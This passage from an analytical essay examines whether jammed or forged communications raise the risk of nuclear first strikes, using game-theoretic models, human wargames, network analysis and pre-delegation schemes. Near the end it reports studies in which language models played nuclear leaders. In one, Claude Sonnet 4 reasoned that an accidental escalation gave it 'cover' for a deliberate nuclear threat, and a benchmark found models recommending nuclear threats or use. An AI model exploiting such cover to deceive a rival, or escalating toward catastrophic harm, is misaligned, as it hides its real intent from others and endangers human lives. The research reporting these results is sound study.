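p = a + kp, which gives p = a/(1 − k).

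Here a is the fear of plain hostility and accidents that a government would have even if its rival were not afraid at all, and k is the share of the rival's fear that the government adds to its own. The formula assumes that both sides have the same a and k, and it works only if k is below 1 and the result is between 0 and 1.

With a at 0.05 and k at 0.5, p is 0.10. If k rises to 0.9, p rises to 0.50, although neither side has become more hostile. That 0.50 is the sum of a series that begins 0.05, 0.045, 0.0405, where each term adds one more step of reasoning about the other side's fears. The first ten terms add up to only about 0.33, so leaders who stop reasoning early will be less frightened than the formula implies.

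A fear of 0.10 is below every threshold in the table. A fear of 0.50 is above the two thresholds for a government confident of cutting its rival's command, but below the thresholds of 0.67 and 0.80. With these numbers, mutual fear leads to a first strike only if at least one side also believes it can cut the other's command.

Reassurance lowers k. If Putin's call of 11 September 2001 had got through, he could have attributed the American alert to fear of terrorists and added little of that fear to his own. Silence raises k, because a leader who hears nothing cannot rule out that the alert is aimed at him. A forged message could raise k further if it made ordinary nervousness look like a plan to attack.

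Reassurance that reaches only one side can still help both. Suppose each side starts with a at 0.05 and k at 0.9, and a credible message lowers the receiver's k to 0.5. The receiver's fear then falls from 0.50 to about 0.14. The sender's k stays at 0.9, but its rival is now less afraid, so the sender's fear falls to about 0.17. The sender benefits only if it knows that its rival received and believed the message.

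Reassuring an adversary takes both a working communication line and a sender able to keep its promise of restraint. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that reassurance weakens if a state hands decisions to AI agents that it cannot easily overrule, or if the adversary merely suspects that it has. Very fast weapons cause a similar problem because the punishment may land before anyone can stop it.

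Analysts could not measure k in a crisis. The formula describes how frightened people might reason, and in Schelling's first model, fully rational players might not reason that way. Schelling acknowledged that people who vaguely sense that a situation is explosive may "respond by exploding", even if the theory behind their fear is wrong.

### Why confirmations never quite settle the matter

A sender can learn that a message arrived by asking for a confirmation, but the receiver then does not know whether the confirmation arrived. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein turned this problem into a puzzle called the electronic mail game.

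Imagine two governments with their forces on alert. Both would gain by standing down together, but the danger of standing down alone outweighs that gain. Country A's leaders learn that a joint stand-down is possible, and their computer sends a message to country B. B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and this continues until a message gets lost. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost. Each country's leaders can see how many messages their own computer has sent.

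In the first case, B's leader has received no message. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* uses a starting chance of 0.51 that there was no message to send. The chance that A sent one and it was lost is 0.49 × 0.10, or 0.049. The probability that A never sent anything, given that nothing arrived, is therefore about 91%, so B stays on alert.

Suppose A's leader has sent a message and received no confirmation. Either the message was lost, which has a probability of 0.10, or it arrived and the confirmation was lost, which has a probability of 0.90 × 0.10, or 0.09. The chance that B received nothing and is staying on alert is therefore 0.10/0.19, or about 53%. Standing down alone would hurt A more than standing down together would help it, so A stays on alert too.

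The same reasoning applies to B after one confirmation, to A after two, and so on. Each message adds a layer of knowledge: first B knows, then A knows that B knows, then B knows that A knows that B knows. Common knowledge requires infinitely many layers, which no finite number of messages can supply. The two governments never stand down, even though at these odds their computers will exchange about ten messages before one is lost.

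According to *Faulty Communication*, the result still holds with more realistic timing of messages and with more than two players. But it also predicts the same deadlock whether a line loses one message in ten or one in a million. If leaders behaved that way, no agreement made by telephone would ever work, so anyone applying the result to real governments should be cautious.

Real leaders would probably act after two or three confirmations. They do not reason through ten steps of "he knows that I know", and they do not expect the other side to either. Once each side suspects that the other will simply act on a good confirmation, the proof no longer works.

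Whether players can coordinate also depends on how messages travel. In *Coordination in an email game without ``almost common knowledge''*, a mediator informs both players in the same way, so neither has to wait for the other's confirmation. They can then coordinate if messages fail rarely enough, and the acceptable failure rate depends on what each player stands to gain or lose. For example, if standing down alone costs four times what standing down together gains, a player who hears from the mediator should stand down as long as fewer than one message in five goes missing. The players could therefore coordinate at a 10% loss rate, which prevents coordination in Rubinstein's version.

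In the original game, extra jamming by AI makes no difference because the players are already deadlocked. With a mediator, or with leaders who settle for a few confirmations, jamming could raise the loss rate until the players are no longer willing to act. Forgery would be worse, because players could no longer trust the confirmations that arrive. In Rubinstein's game, messages can go missing but are never fake.

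Deadlock in the game also means staying on alert rather than attacking. Unreliable communications therefore make it harder to leave a crisis, a less direct danger than making war attractive. Forces that stay on alert longer have more time to make a mistake, and a ceasefire that requires both sides to stop together becomes harder to arrange.

### Backing down

Under Ellsberg's rule, a government chooses between striking and waiting, but in most crises it can also back down. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) used games of escalation to show that a crisis can be completely stable even when each side would do better by striking first than by being struck. He identified four general conditions that guarantee this stability, and argued that analysts had focused too narrowly on first-strike advantages.

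An advantage in striking first need not cause war if governments can back down. A government strikes first because it thinks war is coming anyway and wants to avoid the worst version of it. If giving way would leave it better off than fighting, it will do so before that point. Its rival can foresee this and has less reason to expect an attack. Neither side then comes to believe that war is inevitable, and the spiral depends on that belief.

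If conceding the dispute meant a loss of 20, the loss would be far smaller than 80, and also smaller than the 40 expected by a government confident of cutting its rival's command. Conceding would then be better than striking in every row of the table, provided the concession really ended the danger.

Lost communications threaten that condition. Let r be the chance that the rival attacks anyway, perhaps because it never heard about the concession. With S at 100, the expected loss from conceding is 20 × (1 − r) + 100 × r, or 20 + 80r. If the loss from striking first would be 80, conceding is better as long as r is below 0.75. If that loss would be 40, r must be below 0.25. A leader who is ready to give in but doubts that the message will get through could quite easily put r at 0.25.

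Actions can replace some messages. A government might turn its ships around or send bomber crews home and trust its rival to see this by satellite. But that fails if someone has blinded the satellites, and a suspicious rival may take a real withdrawal for a trick.

A third nuclear power makes stability harder to guarantee. According to *Stability and the lack of control* (Powell, 2009), a crisis among M great powers is completely stable if the chance of war needed to justify a first strike is above (M − 1)/M. For three powers, such as the United States, Russia and China, that is two-thirds. If this chance corresponds to the threshold F/S, the first row of the table passes the test at 0.80, but the figure falls to exactly two-thirds when a state's own command is vulnerable, which just fails. This guarantee of stability then no longer applies, though war does not necessarily follow.

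Other models are less reassuring. The survey notes that Powell's 1989 result assumes complete information, meaning that each side knows what the other wants and can do. Jamming and forgery take away that knowledge. In *Crisis stability games*, Bracken and Shubik (1993; Jerome Bracken, not the Paul Bracken who wrote on NC3) built two more detailed versions of a model of escalation. They found that the solution could switch from holding back to striking first, depending on the game's structure and the values put into it. Wagner (1991), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First*, dropped the assumption of complete information. In his models, a state targets its rival's weapons to convince the rival that the state might strike first as a last resort. A state may therefore deliberately keep its rival's p above zero to gain bargaining power.

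Powell's later paper, *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003), defines a state's resolve as the highest risk of a nuclear strike it would accept to prevail. If both sides know which of them has more resolve, the less resolute one never starts a contest, because it would lose. Serious crises arise only when each side thinks it may have more resolve. Each then takes steps that increase the danger, expecting the other to back down. Disruption that hides a rival's resolve could therefore start a crisis that better information would have prevented, and prolong it after one side would otherwise have backed down.

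Instability may also make governments more careful. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) models two countries deciding whether to fight a conventional war that they know could turn nuclear. If one can destroy most of the other's weapons, both have a motive to strike first once fighting begins. Both foresee this, so they avoid fighting. In data on nuclear-armed pairs of countries from 1950 to 1992, moving from an unstable to a stable nuclear balance was associated with a 950% increase in the probability of a military dispute.

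That figure rests on only 46 disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as actual fighting. The measures of stability count warheads and the means to deliver them, not the quality of communications. More seriously for this question, the caution depends on both sides knowing about the danger before they start to fight. If a government learns of a weakness in a command network only when an outage reveals it in the third week of a war, it has already made the choice to fight, which knowing earlier might have prevented.

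### Deception that protects weapons

Many analysts worry that AI will lower the threshold by making nuclear forces easier to find. Missile submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive because an attacker does not know where they are. If software could locate them by combining satellite images, sonar and radio intercepts, a first strike might destroy most of them. F would fall for the attacker and S would rise for the target, much as they do with a vulnerable command system.

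Edward Geist of RAND disputes this in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). His case begins with the quality of the data. Lin (2025) explains in a review, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, that an analyst who receives unreliable reports needs a theory about which ones to ignore. The reports cannot supply that theory, because any report that supports it might be unreliable too. Extra sensors do not solve this problem, and they can make the result worse if the theory is wrong.

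Geist also draws on computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. Many arrangements of hidden launchers may fit the same sensor readings. More readings rule out some arrangements but also make the calculation larger, and in the worst case the work grows faster than anyone can add computing power. An attacker can use the answer only if it arrives before the launchers move again.

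Lin adds that the worst case may seldom arise and that an approximate answer may be good enough. But an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power has less room for approximation than most, since a handful of surviving missiles could destroy several cities. Better AI may make more of the ordinary cases solvable, even though it does not remove the worst case, so this part of Geist's argument is less reassuring than it first appears.

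Geist's argument about countermeasures is stronger. The country that hides its weapons knows how they work and can test tricks against its own sensors, while the attacker has to guess which tricks it will meet. When radar made bombers visible, they began to fly low and drop strips of metal foil. When missile defences appeared, missile designers added decoys and multiple warheads. According to Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist calls the modern equivalents "fog-of-war machines", which include faked signals, altered images and physical objects designed to fool the software that identifies targets.

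AI that corrupts information can make a first strike less attractive, because successful deception raises F and with it the threshold. An attacker who believed he could destroy most of his rival's launchers might have put F at 40. Once he suspects that half of them are decoys, he must expect much heavier retaliation, and F returns to 80 or more. If he has no hope of limiting retaliation, F approaches S and the threshold approaches 1.

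However, the same techniques can corrupt other kinds of information. Insight Turkey describes Geist's idea of giving every sensor reading several plausible meanings. This is useful when an adversary is trying to tell which of ten trucks carries a missile, but dangerous when it is trying to tell whether a missile is on its way. A hundred decoy launchers leaving their bases could protect the real ones but also look like preparation for an attack, which would raise p just as F was rising.

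Hiding its forces also makes it harder for a country to keep in touch with them. A submarine that confirms an order by radio can give away its position. Hidden weapons deter less if the government doubts it can reach them.

Geist's argument that AI will not soon make hidden weapons easy to find is persuasive, because the hider has real advantages and attackers have been promised perfect awareness before. But it gives little reassurance about a leader who cannot tell a real message from a forged one. Insight Turkey notes that the book contains no specific proposals for managing crises and little about South Asia or the Middle East. Short missile flight times in South Asia would leave leaders very little time to sort out a confusing signal.

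### Which information goes missing

Whether disruption makes a first strike more attractive depends on what leaders can no longer find out.

| Information lost | Main change | Case for striking first |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's intentions | Raises k, and so p | Stronger |
| The state and whereabouts of one's own forces | Raises S | Stronger |
| The location of the rival's weapons | Raises F | Weaker |

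The size of each effect depends on the others. Losing sight of the rival's intentions might raise p to 0.50, but a government with secure command and no hope of disarming its rival has a threshold of 0.80 and should still wait. If it also doubts its own command, the threshold falls to 0.67, and it should still wait, though with much less room for error. The danger comes when leaders in that position also believe they can cut the rival's command, because the threshold then falls to 0.33, below p. In peacetime, governments can make their rivals less likely to believe this by making their own command systems visibly hard to cut.

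Horowitz argues that a state sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has less reason to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces, while a state that doubts it could may automate warning or response to save time. Those faster systems could then make the other side more afraid of an accidental attack. Horowitz adds that it is too early in militaries' use of AI to test this against evidence.

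An attacker cannot always choose which information the other side loses. When nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, satellites or links, which is called entanglement, one attack can cut off several kinds of information at once. A country might jam a satellite to hide its missile launchers, which ought to make a first strike against it less attractive. But if that satellite also carries its rival's orders to submarines, the rival now has to worry about whether it could still retaliate, and it can no longer see the launchers when it most wants to know why they are moving.

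## Checking the theory against wargames

In theory, a government with a vulnerable command system has more reason to strike first. Researchers can't test this on real governments, but they can put people in an imaginary crisis and record their choices. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the same wargame with 580 players in 115 teams over two years.

### One crisis, four kinds of team

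Each team acted as the cabinet of a country called Our State, with one player as head of state and the others as ministers and advisers. Its rival, Other State, had equal forces, and both could launch nuclear weapons from land, sea and air. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a region of Our State, declares the region its own and threatens to defend it by any means, "including the nuclear option". In the second, it invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Teams chose from a list of 16 actions and explained their plans in writing. Each player then answered a survey about the reasons for the team's choices.

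The teams differed only in the information they received in two handouts. One covered whether they had an exploit, a way to take advantage of a software flaw, in the nuclear command system (NC3) of their rival, Other State. The exploit had "a high probability of success" and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. The other covered, in almost identical words, whether Other State had such an exploit against Our State. Some teams had only the exploit, some only the vulnerability, some both and some neither.

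If fear of losing control makes governments strike first, the teams with only the vulnerability should have been the quickest to launch. Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, warned of this in 1987, writing that alarming studies of their own weaknesses could lead the superpowers to "take seriously the need to strike first".

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, nine of the 97 teams that played it did, and all nine had the exploit.

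| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | about 23% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | had none | had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | had none | had none | 0% |

In the second scenario, 81% of all teams put their nuclear forces on alert. The share was almost 90% among teams with the exploit and lowest among teams with only the vulnerability.

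All nine nuclear attacks came from teams with the exploit, and luck is a poor explanation for that, even with so few attacks. About half the teams had the exploit, so if it made no difference, the chance of all nine attacks coming from that half would be roughly 1 in 500. If vulnerability pushed governments to strike, teams with both the vulnerability and the exploit should have launched more often than teams with only the exploit. They launched less often (11% versus 21%), but the difference amounts to two or three teams, which is too few to prove much.

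### Why vulnerable teams held back

Among players with only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second thought it had made their team more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that an order would get through. One said the team "thought NC3 might be compromised", and another doubted whether "our nuclear deterrence was real". Others did not want to be the first to use nuclear weapons. One head of state who pressed for a nuclear attack reported being "overruled and impeached" by colleagues.

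In the written plans, no team gave fear of a cyber attack as a reason to use nuclear weapons. In the surveys, only one vulnerable team had a majority who thought the vulnerability had encouraged nuclear use, and that team also had the exploit.

This is good evidence against the claim that a vulnerable command system makes leaders rush to launch, but it cannot rule out a weaker effect that would still be terrible. Just over 20 teams played the second scenario with the vulnerability alone. If each had a one-in-ten chance of launching, there would still be about a one-in-ten chance that none of them did.

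This restraint also carries a risk, because a government that holds fire when it doubts its weapons will work has a weak deterrent, and a rival who knows this may take more risks. Several teams saw the problem and looked for a way to make sure their forces would fire even without orders.

### Confidence was the greater danger

Most teams that had the exploit used it once the crisis got worse. Many players considered the exploit less likely to escalate the conflict than an air strike because it was covert. They also knew the exploit might stop working, which gave them a reason not to wait. Some teams with both the exploit and the vulnerability assumed their rival was already inside their system and attacked to "buy time".

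The exploit also encouraged other attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams' plans included a counterforce campaign, which targets an opponent's weapons and command system rather than its cities. Twenty of these teams intended to use the cyber attack alone, 19 combined it with other kinds of attack, and four left it out. One team proposed to disable Other State's NC3, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional strikes and then retake the lost territory. If the cyber attack wore off early, Other State would find its nuclear forces under attack while it could still launch the weapons that remained.

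Schneider and colleagues attribute this behaviour to overconfidence. Players also had good reason to trust the exploit, because the handout told them it would probably work. But more than 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans for the second scenario, although nothing in the game suggested they could attack the rival's NC3. Players also treated similar information differently depending on whom it favoured. Many vulnerable teams planned to repair the flaw, even though the handout stated that it was unclear how. Both facts suggest that people overrate cyber weapons without much encouragement, and talk of AI-designed attacks could make that worse.

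A few teams refrained from using the exploit. Some feared nuclear retaliation, and one wanted to leave the rival's command system working "to avoid unintended effects".

Vulnerable teams often turned to pre-delegation, giving lower commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Others wanted to automate the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to inform Other State. Under such an order, a nuclear war could start from a cyber attack that killed nobody or from an equipment failure that a commander mistook for an attack.

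These teams hoped that the announcement would deter the rival, but no one was playing the rival. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested how people on the receiving end react. They asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO. All three groups gave some, though inconsistent, evidence that a nuclear threat is more credible or more effective if a machine would carry it out. Members of the public also thought the automated threat was more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use, but the politicians did not. A government that wants to look resolute may therefore see an advantage in automation, even if it makes an accident more likely.

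### Which kind of lost contact the game tested

The vulnerability in the game threatened leaders' link to their own nuclear forces, but players did not lose contact with Other State, and many of their plans relied on diplomacy. They also knew what the danger was and who was behind it. In a real outage, leaders might not know whether an enemy, a storm or a software update had cut the line, and they might have no way to ask the other side.

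Nobody played Other State, and each scenario lasted one move. A team could put its forces on alert without seeing its rival do the same, so the game could not produce the spiral of mutual fear that is one of the main reasons to expect losing contact to be dangerous.

Schneider and colleagues made the exploit more powerful than a real one is likely to be, reasoning that if such an extreme weapon had no effect on players, a weaker one would have none either. The restraint of the vulnerable teams is more convincing as a result, because even a severe threat to their command did not cause them to launch. But the aggression of the teams that had the exploit is harder to apply to real governments, whose advisers could seldom promise them such a powerful weapon.

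About 71% of the players were American. The others came from more than 30 countries, including India and Pakistan but not Russia, China or North Korea, whose leaders might react differently to a threat against their command. The players ranged from students to a former head of state, and 16% had nuclear expertise. The game did not include AI, so the results show how people respond to a cyber threat but not whether forged voices or machine-written reports would change their decisions.

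### Why the shape of a network may matter

Scholars who start from nuclear theory tend to expect cyber attacks to cause escalation, while those who study actual cyber attacks usually find that crises did not become more violent. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) argues that both groups have overlooked the structure of the networks under attack.

A network consists of nodes, such as radars, command posts and submarines, and the links between them. A node with many links is a hub. A network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can disable much of it. A network of many small nodes with several routes between them can keep working after losing some nodes. Schneider combines this difference with entanglement to predict which kind of nuclear use each design makes more likely.

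| | Few large hubs | Many small nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Entangled with conventional forces | Inadvertent nuclear use | Accidental nuclear use |
| Separate from conventional forces | Deliberate nuclear use | Most resistant to attack, but the slowest and most expensive |

Suppose a country sends all its nuclear orders through two command centres that do nothing else. An attacker who gets into both knows he has hit nuclear command and can expect the attack to prevent most of the retaliation, which makes a planned first strike tempting.

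If the two centres that command a country's nuclear forces also direct its tanks and aircraft, an enemy commander may attack them just to win a conventional battle. The country sees an attack on its nuclear command and may respond with nuclear weapons. This is called inadvertent escalation, nuclear use that results from conventional operations not intended to cause it.

If hundreds of small, shared nodes replaced the two centres, no single node would be worth much to an attacker, who could not be sure what an attack would achieve. But neither side would fully understand such a complicated system, so a small intrusion could have unforeseen effects. If forces were already on alert, a crew could launch nuclear weapons because of a fault or a misunderstood order, without any leader having decided to.

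The scheme helps explain the 2023 results. An exploit that stops a country from launching at all would be realistic only against a highly centralised network, as Schneider and colleagues acknowledged at the time. Their game therefore tested the design that most favours deliberate nuclear use, and the nuclear attacks came from teams that thought they could disable such a network. Studies of weaker attacks on more dispersed networks would probably find less escalation.

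Real systems do not fit neatly into a single category. The United States used to depend on a few warning satellites that served only nuclear forces. It now has many more sensors, which also serve conventional forces, but they send their data to a small number of processing centres. Destroying one sensor therefore achieves less than it once did, but the processing centres have become more valuable targets.

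The scheme also relies on a mathematical result about nodes lost at random, but attackers look for the busiest node or for a flaw that many nodes share.

### Why false data may be worse than a dead line

Schneider considers command posts the most dangerous weak points if attackers could reach them, but also the hardest to attack. She ranks attacks on trust in data as the greatest danger overall because they are both harmful and more feasible.

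Cutting the power to a processing centre gains an attacker little time, since the centre probably has a generator, and it alerts the staff. If the attacker alters the data instead, the staff may not notice, and the centre keeps sending out its conclusions. Machine learning adds to the problem because operators often cannot trace how the software combined thousands of readings into a single warning. If they find one false reading, they cannot easily tell which others to believe and may come to distrust the whole system.

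Distrust raises the risk of nuclear use indirectly, through what governments do in response. Schneider notes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, and doubts made vulnerable players in the 2023 game more restrained. But a government that fears it will be blinded or cut off may put its forces on alert and give lower commanders authority to launch. A minor fault could then be enough to cause an accident.

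Some players took those precautions, which supports the early part of this argument. The last step, from a nervous crew to an accidental launch, has not been tested. Software can also discard a sensor reading that disagrees with all the others, so an attacker feeding in false data would probably have to corrupt the centre that combines the readings, which is much harder than deceiving one radar.

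### Newer experiments come close but miss the question

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 directly tests whether AI disruption of communications makes leaders more likely to use nuclear weapons first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) describes the closest match, an exercise in Geneva on 18 February 2026. Diplomats, policy experts and technologists played out a crisis among four fictional nuclear powers. Damage to undersea cables cut internet and secure military links, and more failures followed over several turns.

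As the links failed, players found it harder to tell deliberate deception from technical faults. They tried social media and public speeches, but these raised new doubts about what to believe. Messages through intermediaries were easier to authenticate but could take too long. The organisers concluded that a lack of reliable communications could speed up escalation.

That conclusion fits the theory, but the exercise is weak evidence for it. The findings are preliminary and include no figures for nuclear use. There was also no comparison group whose communications kept working, so players might have escalated just as quickly without the failures. The Institute for Security and Technology also promotes its own crisis communication system, so it has an interest in showing that existing ones fail. The more useful result is the players' confusion about what had caused the failures, which could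 not have arisen in the 2023 game because its players knew the cause.

A NATO experiment in late 2025 did use AI forgeries. According to Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness*, experienced planners ordered an attack on a fictional region because of a fake news report. The account comes from Reality Defender, which supplied the fakes and sells software to detect them. If it is accurate, a forgery can influence professionals as well as the public. But an attack order from military planners is very different from a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

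Other researchers have replaced the human players with AI. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model announced an intended action and then chose its actual one, which could be different. The game sometimes replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent a garbled order, a disobedient officer or a technical failure. Only the side that had the accident was told that the action was accidental.

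Such accidents happened in 86% of the games. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began this way, when the game turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into a full attack. The rules of the game caused this escalation, so it shows how a garbled order could be disastrous but not how the models behave. Their responses to accidents are better evidence of that. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned that its accident might give it "cover" for a deliberate nuclear threat, because the rival would take both moves for a single plan. Explaining the accident would have removed that cover.

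At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games. The human teams in 2023 used nuclear weapons in 9% of the second scenarios. The games are too different for a strict comparison, but the gap is a reason not to treat language models as substitutes for human leaders. A commentary in War on the Rocks criticises readers who took Payne's results as proof that AI would make real military systems more dangerous. Payne's games never cut off messages between rivals, though the messages were sometimes dishonest.

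Answers can differ between models, and even when one model answers the same question again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios. In the scenarios about escalation, 8% to 23% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, depending on the model. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised this share for three of the eight models. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. These results matter for any staff that consults such a model in a crisis, but the study did not test how lost or fake messages affect the answers.

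A direct test would put live teams on both sides and randomly assign them a working line, a silent one or one that carries forged messages. It would need many teams. If a silent line doubled the share of teams that used nuclear weapons from 9% to 18%, researchers would need about 225 teams in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Comparing just two of the three conditions would take about 450 teams, roughly four times as many as Schneider and colleagues assembled in two years. A smaller experiment could still measure alerts and pre-delegation, which are more common than nuclear attacks and may come before them.

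## Deciding who may act when headquarters cannot be reached

A submarine captain who hears nothing from headquarters may not know whether his receiver has failed or his country has been destroyed. His government has to decide in peacetime what he may do in that situation. Nuclear weapons must always work when their use is ordered and never be used without authorization. While messages get through, a government can meet both requirements by locking the weapons with a code that only headquarters holds and sending the code with the launch order. When messages don't get through, the requirements conflict, a problem that the political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never dilemma" in 1992.

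If a crew needs a code from headquarters to launch, an attack that destroys headquarters also stops the crew from retaliating. A crew that already has the code can retaliate, but it can also fire by mistake or against its government's wishes. Designers therefore have to decide what a crew may do when it loses contact. A fail-safe design forbids a launch without an order, while a fail-deadly design permits one if there are also other signs of attack. AI-assisted jamming and intrusion could make crews lose contact more often, and a bad choice would then do more harm.

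### American command links in the 1980s

In the winter of 1981–82, John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution published "Nuclear Decapitation" in *Foreign Policy*. American strategists were then debating whether Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in their silos, but Steinbruner thought the command system was in more danger than the missiles. He estimated that fewer than 100 well-aimed warheads could damage the command system so badly that nobody could coordinate the surviving forces.

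Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, reached a similar conclusion in his book *Strategic Command and Control* (1985). He argued that analysts had judged deterrence by counting the weapons that would survive an attack and had taken for granted the system that would direct them. Ashton Carter examined the system's technical weaknesses, including its vulnerability to the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere, which can damage electronics across a continent.

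Steinbruner thought a decapitation strike would not prevent retaliation, because some submarine, bomber and silo crews would probably still fire. But he expected a nuclear war to be beyond anyone's control soon after the first few dozen explosions, so such a strike would very likely destroy the ability to end the war. Blair warned that if the command system would not survive an attack, a president had a strong reason to launch on warning, before he knew whether the attack was real.

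The Reagan administration had made communications a priority of its weapons programme in October 1981, before Steinbruner's article appeared. The navy replaced its propeller-driven relay planes with jets that trail miles of wire antenna to send orders to submarines. The air force began work on Milstar, a set of jam-resistant satellites, and built part of a network of emergency radio towers before Congress stopped funding the network. Until 1990 the air force kept a general in the air around the clock, in an aircraft that could take over if headquarters were destroyed.

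Unlike every other remedy, better communication links help a government stop its forces as well as launch them. But no link is certain to survive, so each nuclear-armed state also needs a rule for who may act when its links fail.

### Strict central control

Under strict central control, only the national leader or a legal successor may order a launch, and forces that receive no order do not fire. Published American policy today comes close to this. Strict central control gives the best protection against unauthorised use. It also makes a war easier to stop, because units that have lost contact hold their fire without needing to be told.

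The drawback is that it gives an attacker the most reason to hope that he can escape with little retaliation by killing the leader and the successors or cutting them off. In the earlier illustration, that hope lowered the threshold for a first strike from 0.80 to 0.40.

A government with poor military communications may respond by planning to launch on warning, as Blair feared. This guards against a mistaken launch by subordinate commanders but raises the risk that national leaders will order one.

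### Pre-delegation

Delegating launch authority in advance removes most of what an attacker would gain by killing the leader. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this in various circumstances. Eisenhower's instructions, declassified decades later, let certain senior commanders respond to an attack that left no time or means to consult the president.

An attacker who knows about such orders has to expect heavy retaliation even if he destroys the capital. But Washington kept its arrangements secret, so they could hardly deter a Soviet planner who didn't know about them. North Korea, by contrast, has made its policy public. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not specify whether officers or machines would launch it. An attack might also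 "endanger" the system without destroying it, so a conventional air raid or a computer intrusion could conceivably trigger a strike.

The risk of a wrongful launch grows with the number of commanders who have the authority to launch. Suppose each has a 0.5% chance of launching wrongly in a crisis. With ten commanders acting independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. If each also has an even, independent chance of surviving a real attack and retaliating, the chance that at least one retaliates is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%.

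| Commanders with authority | At least one retaliates after a real attack | At least one launches wrongly in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 94% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 4.9% |

These numbers are invented, but similar numbers produce the same pattern. The first few commanders make retaliation much more likely and later ones add little, but each adds almost the same risk of a wrongful launch. Going from four commanders to ten makes retaliation six percentage points more likely and more than doubles the risk of a wrongful launch. A government that feels it must delegate should therefore choose only a few commanders, preferably ones whose weapons could survive without being used quickly.

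The commanders' errors may not be independent. If all ten receive the same forged report of an attack on the capital, they may all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, the chance of any wrongful launch falls back to 0.5%, but a wrongful launch would involve all ten commanders. AI-made forgeries are worrying because one convincing fake can reach every commander at once.

Requiring two officers to agree makes a mistaken launch less likely. If each has an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly favouring a launch, the chance that both do is 1 in 40,000. On the Soviet submarine B-59 in 1962, by some accounts, one officer's objection prevented the launch of a nuclear torpedo. But the rule also makes genuine orders less likely to be carried out. If each officer independently has a 95% chance of obeying, both will obey only about 90% of the time.

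Pre-delegation works worst when a government is trying to stop the fighting. A government that agrees to a ceasefire must reach every commander who might still fire, and the damage that brought their authority into effect also makes them harder to reach. If there are ten commanders and the government has a 90% chance of reaching each one, its chance of reaching all ten is only 35%.

Delegation can also frighten the other side. Suppose both governments in the earlier model of mutual fear delegate, and the basic fear, a, rises from 0.05 to 0.08. If each side adds half of its rival's fear to its own (k = 0.5), the estimated chance of attack rises from 0.10 to 0.16, which is tolerable. If k is 0.9, it rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the level at which even a government with secure command would consider striking first.

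The conditions for using the authority matter as much as the number of people who hold it. Some teams in the 2023 wargame were ready to let commanders fire after a cyber attack on their command system. Requiring confirmed nuclear explosions on home territory, followed by many hours without contact, would be much safer, because neither a software fault nor a jammer could cause the explosions.

### Sealed instructions

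Each new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each of the country's missile submarines. Each letter goes into a safe on board, and the captain opens it only if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the British government. He reportedly checks, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

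The British prime minister's "letters of last resort" contain instructions for submarine captains, but no prime minister has published one. According to the historian Peter Hennessy and others who have studied the system, the choices include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the captain, and placing the submarine under an ally's command. The letters differ from ordinary pre-delegation because the prime minister can make the decision in advance and leave the captain only to judge whether the conditions have arisen.

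An attacker who destroyed London might still face retaliation. That possibility probably deters about as well as a firm promise of retaliation would, since one submarine carries enough warheads to destroy many cities. The submarine is also hard to find, so the captain can spend days checking before he opens the safe.

The risk of accidental use seems low, mainly because so few people are involved. Britain normally has one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol, so it relies on the judgement of one captain and his crew instead of ten scattered headquarters. But the crew can fire without a code from outside, so the safeguards are discipline and procedure. A long communications failure, together with false news reports that Britain had been attacked, would severely test those safeguards.

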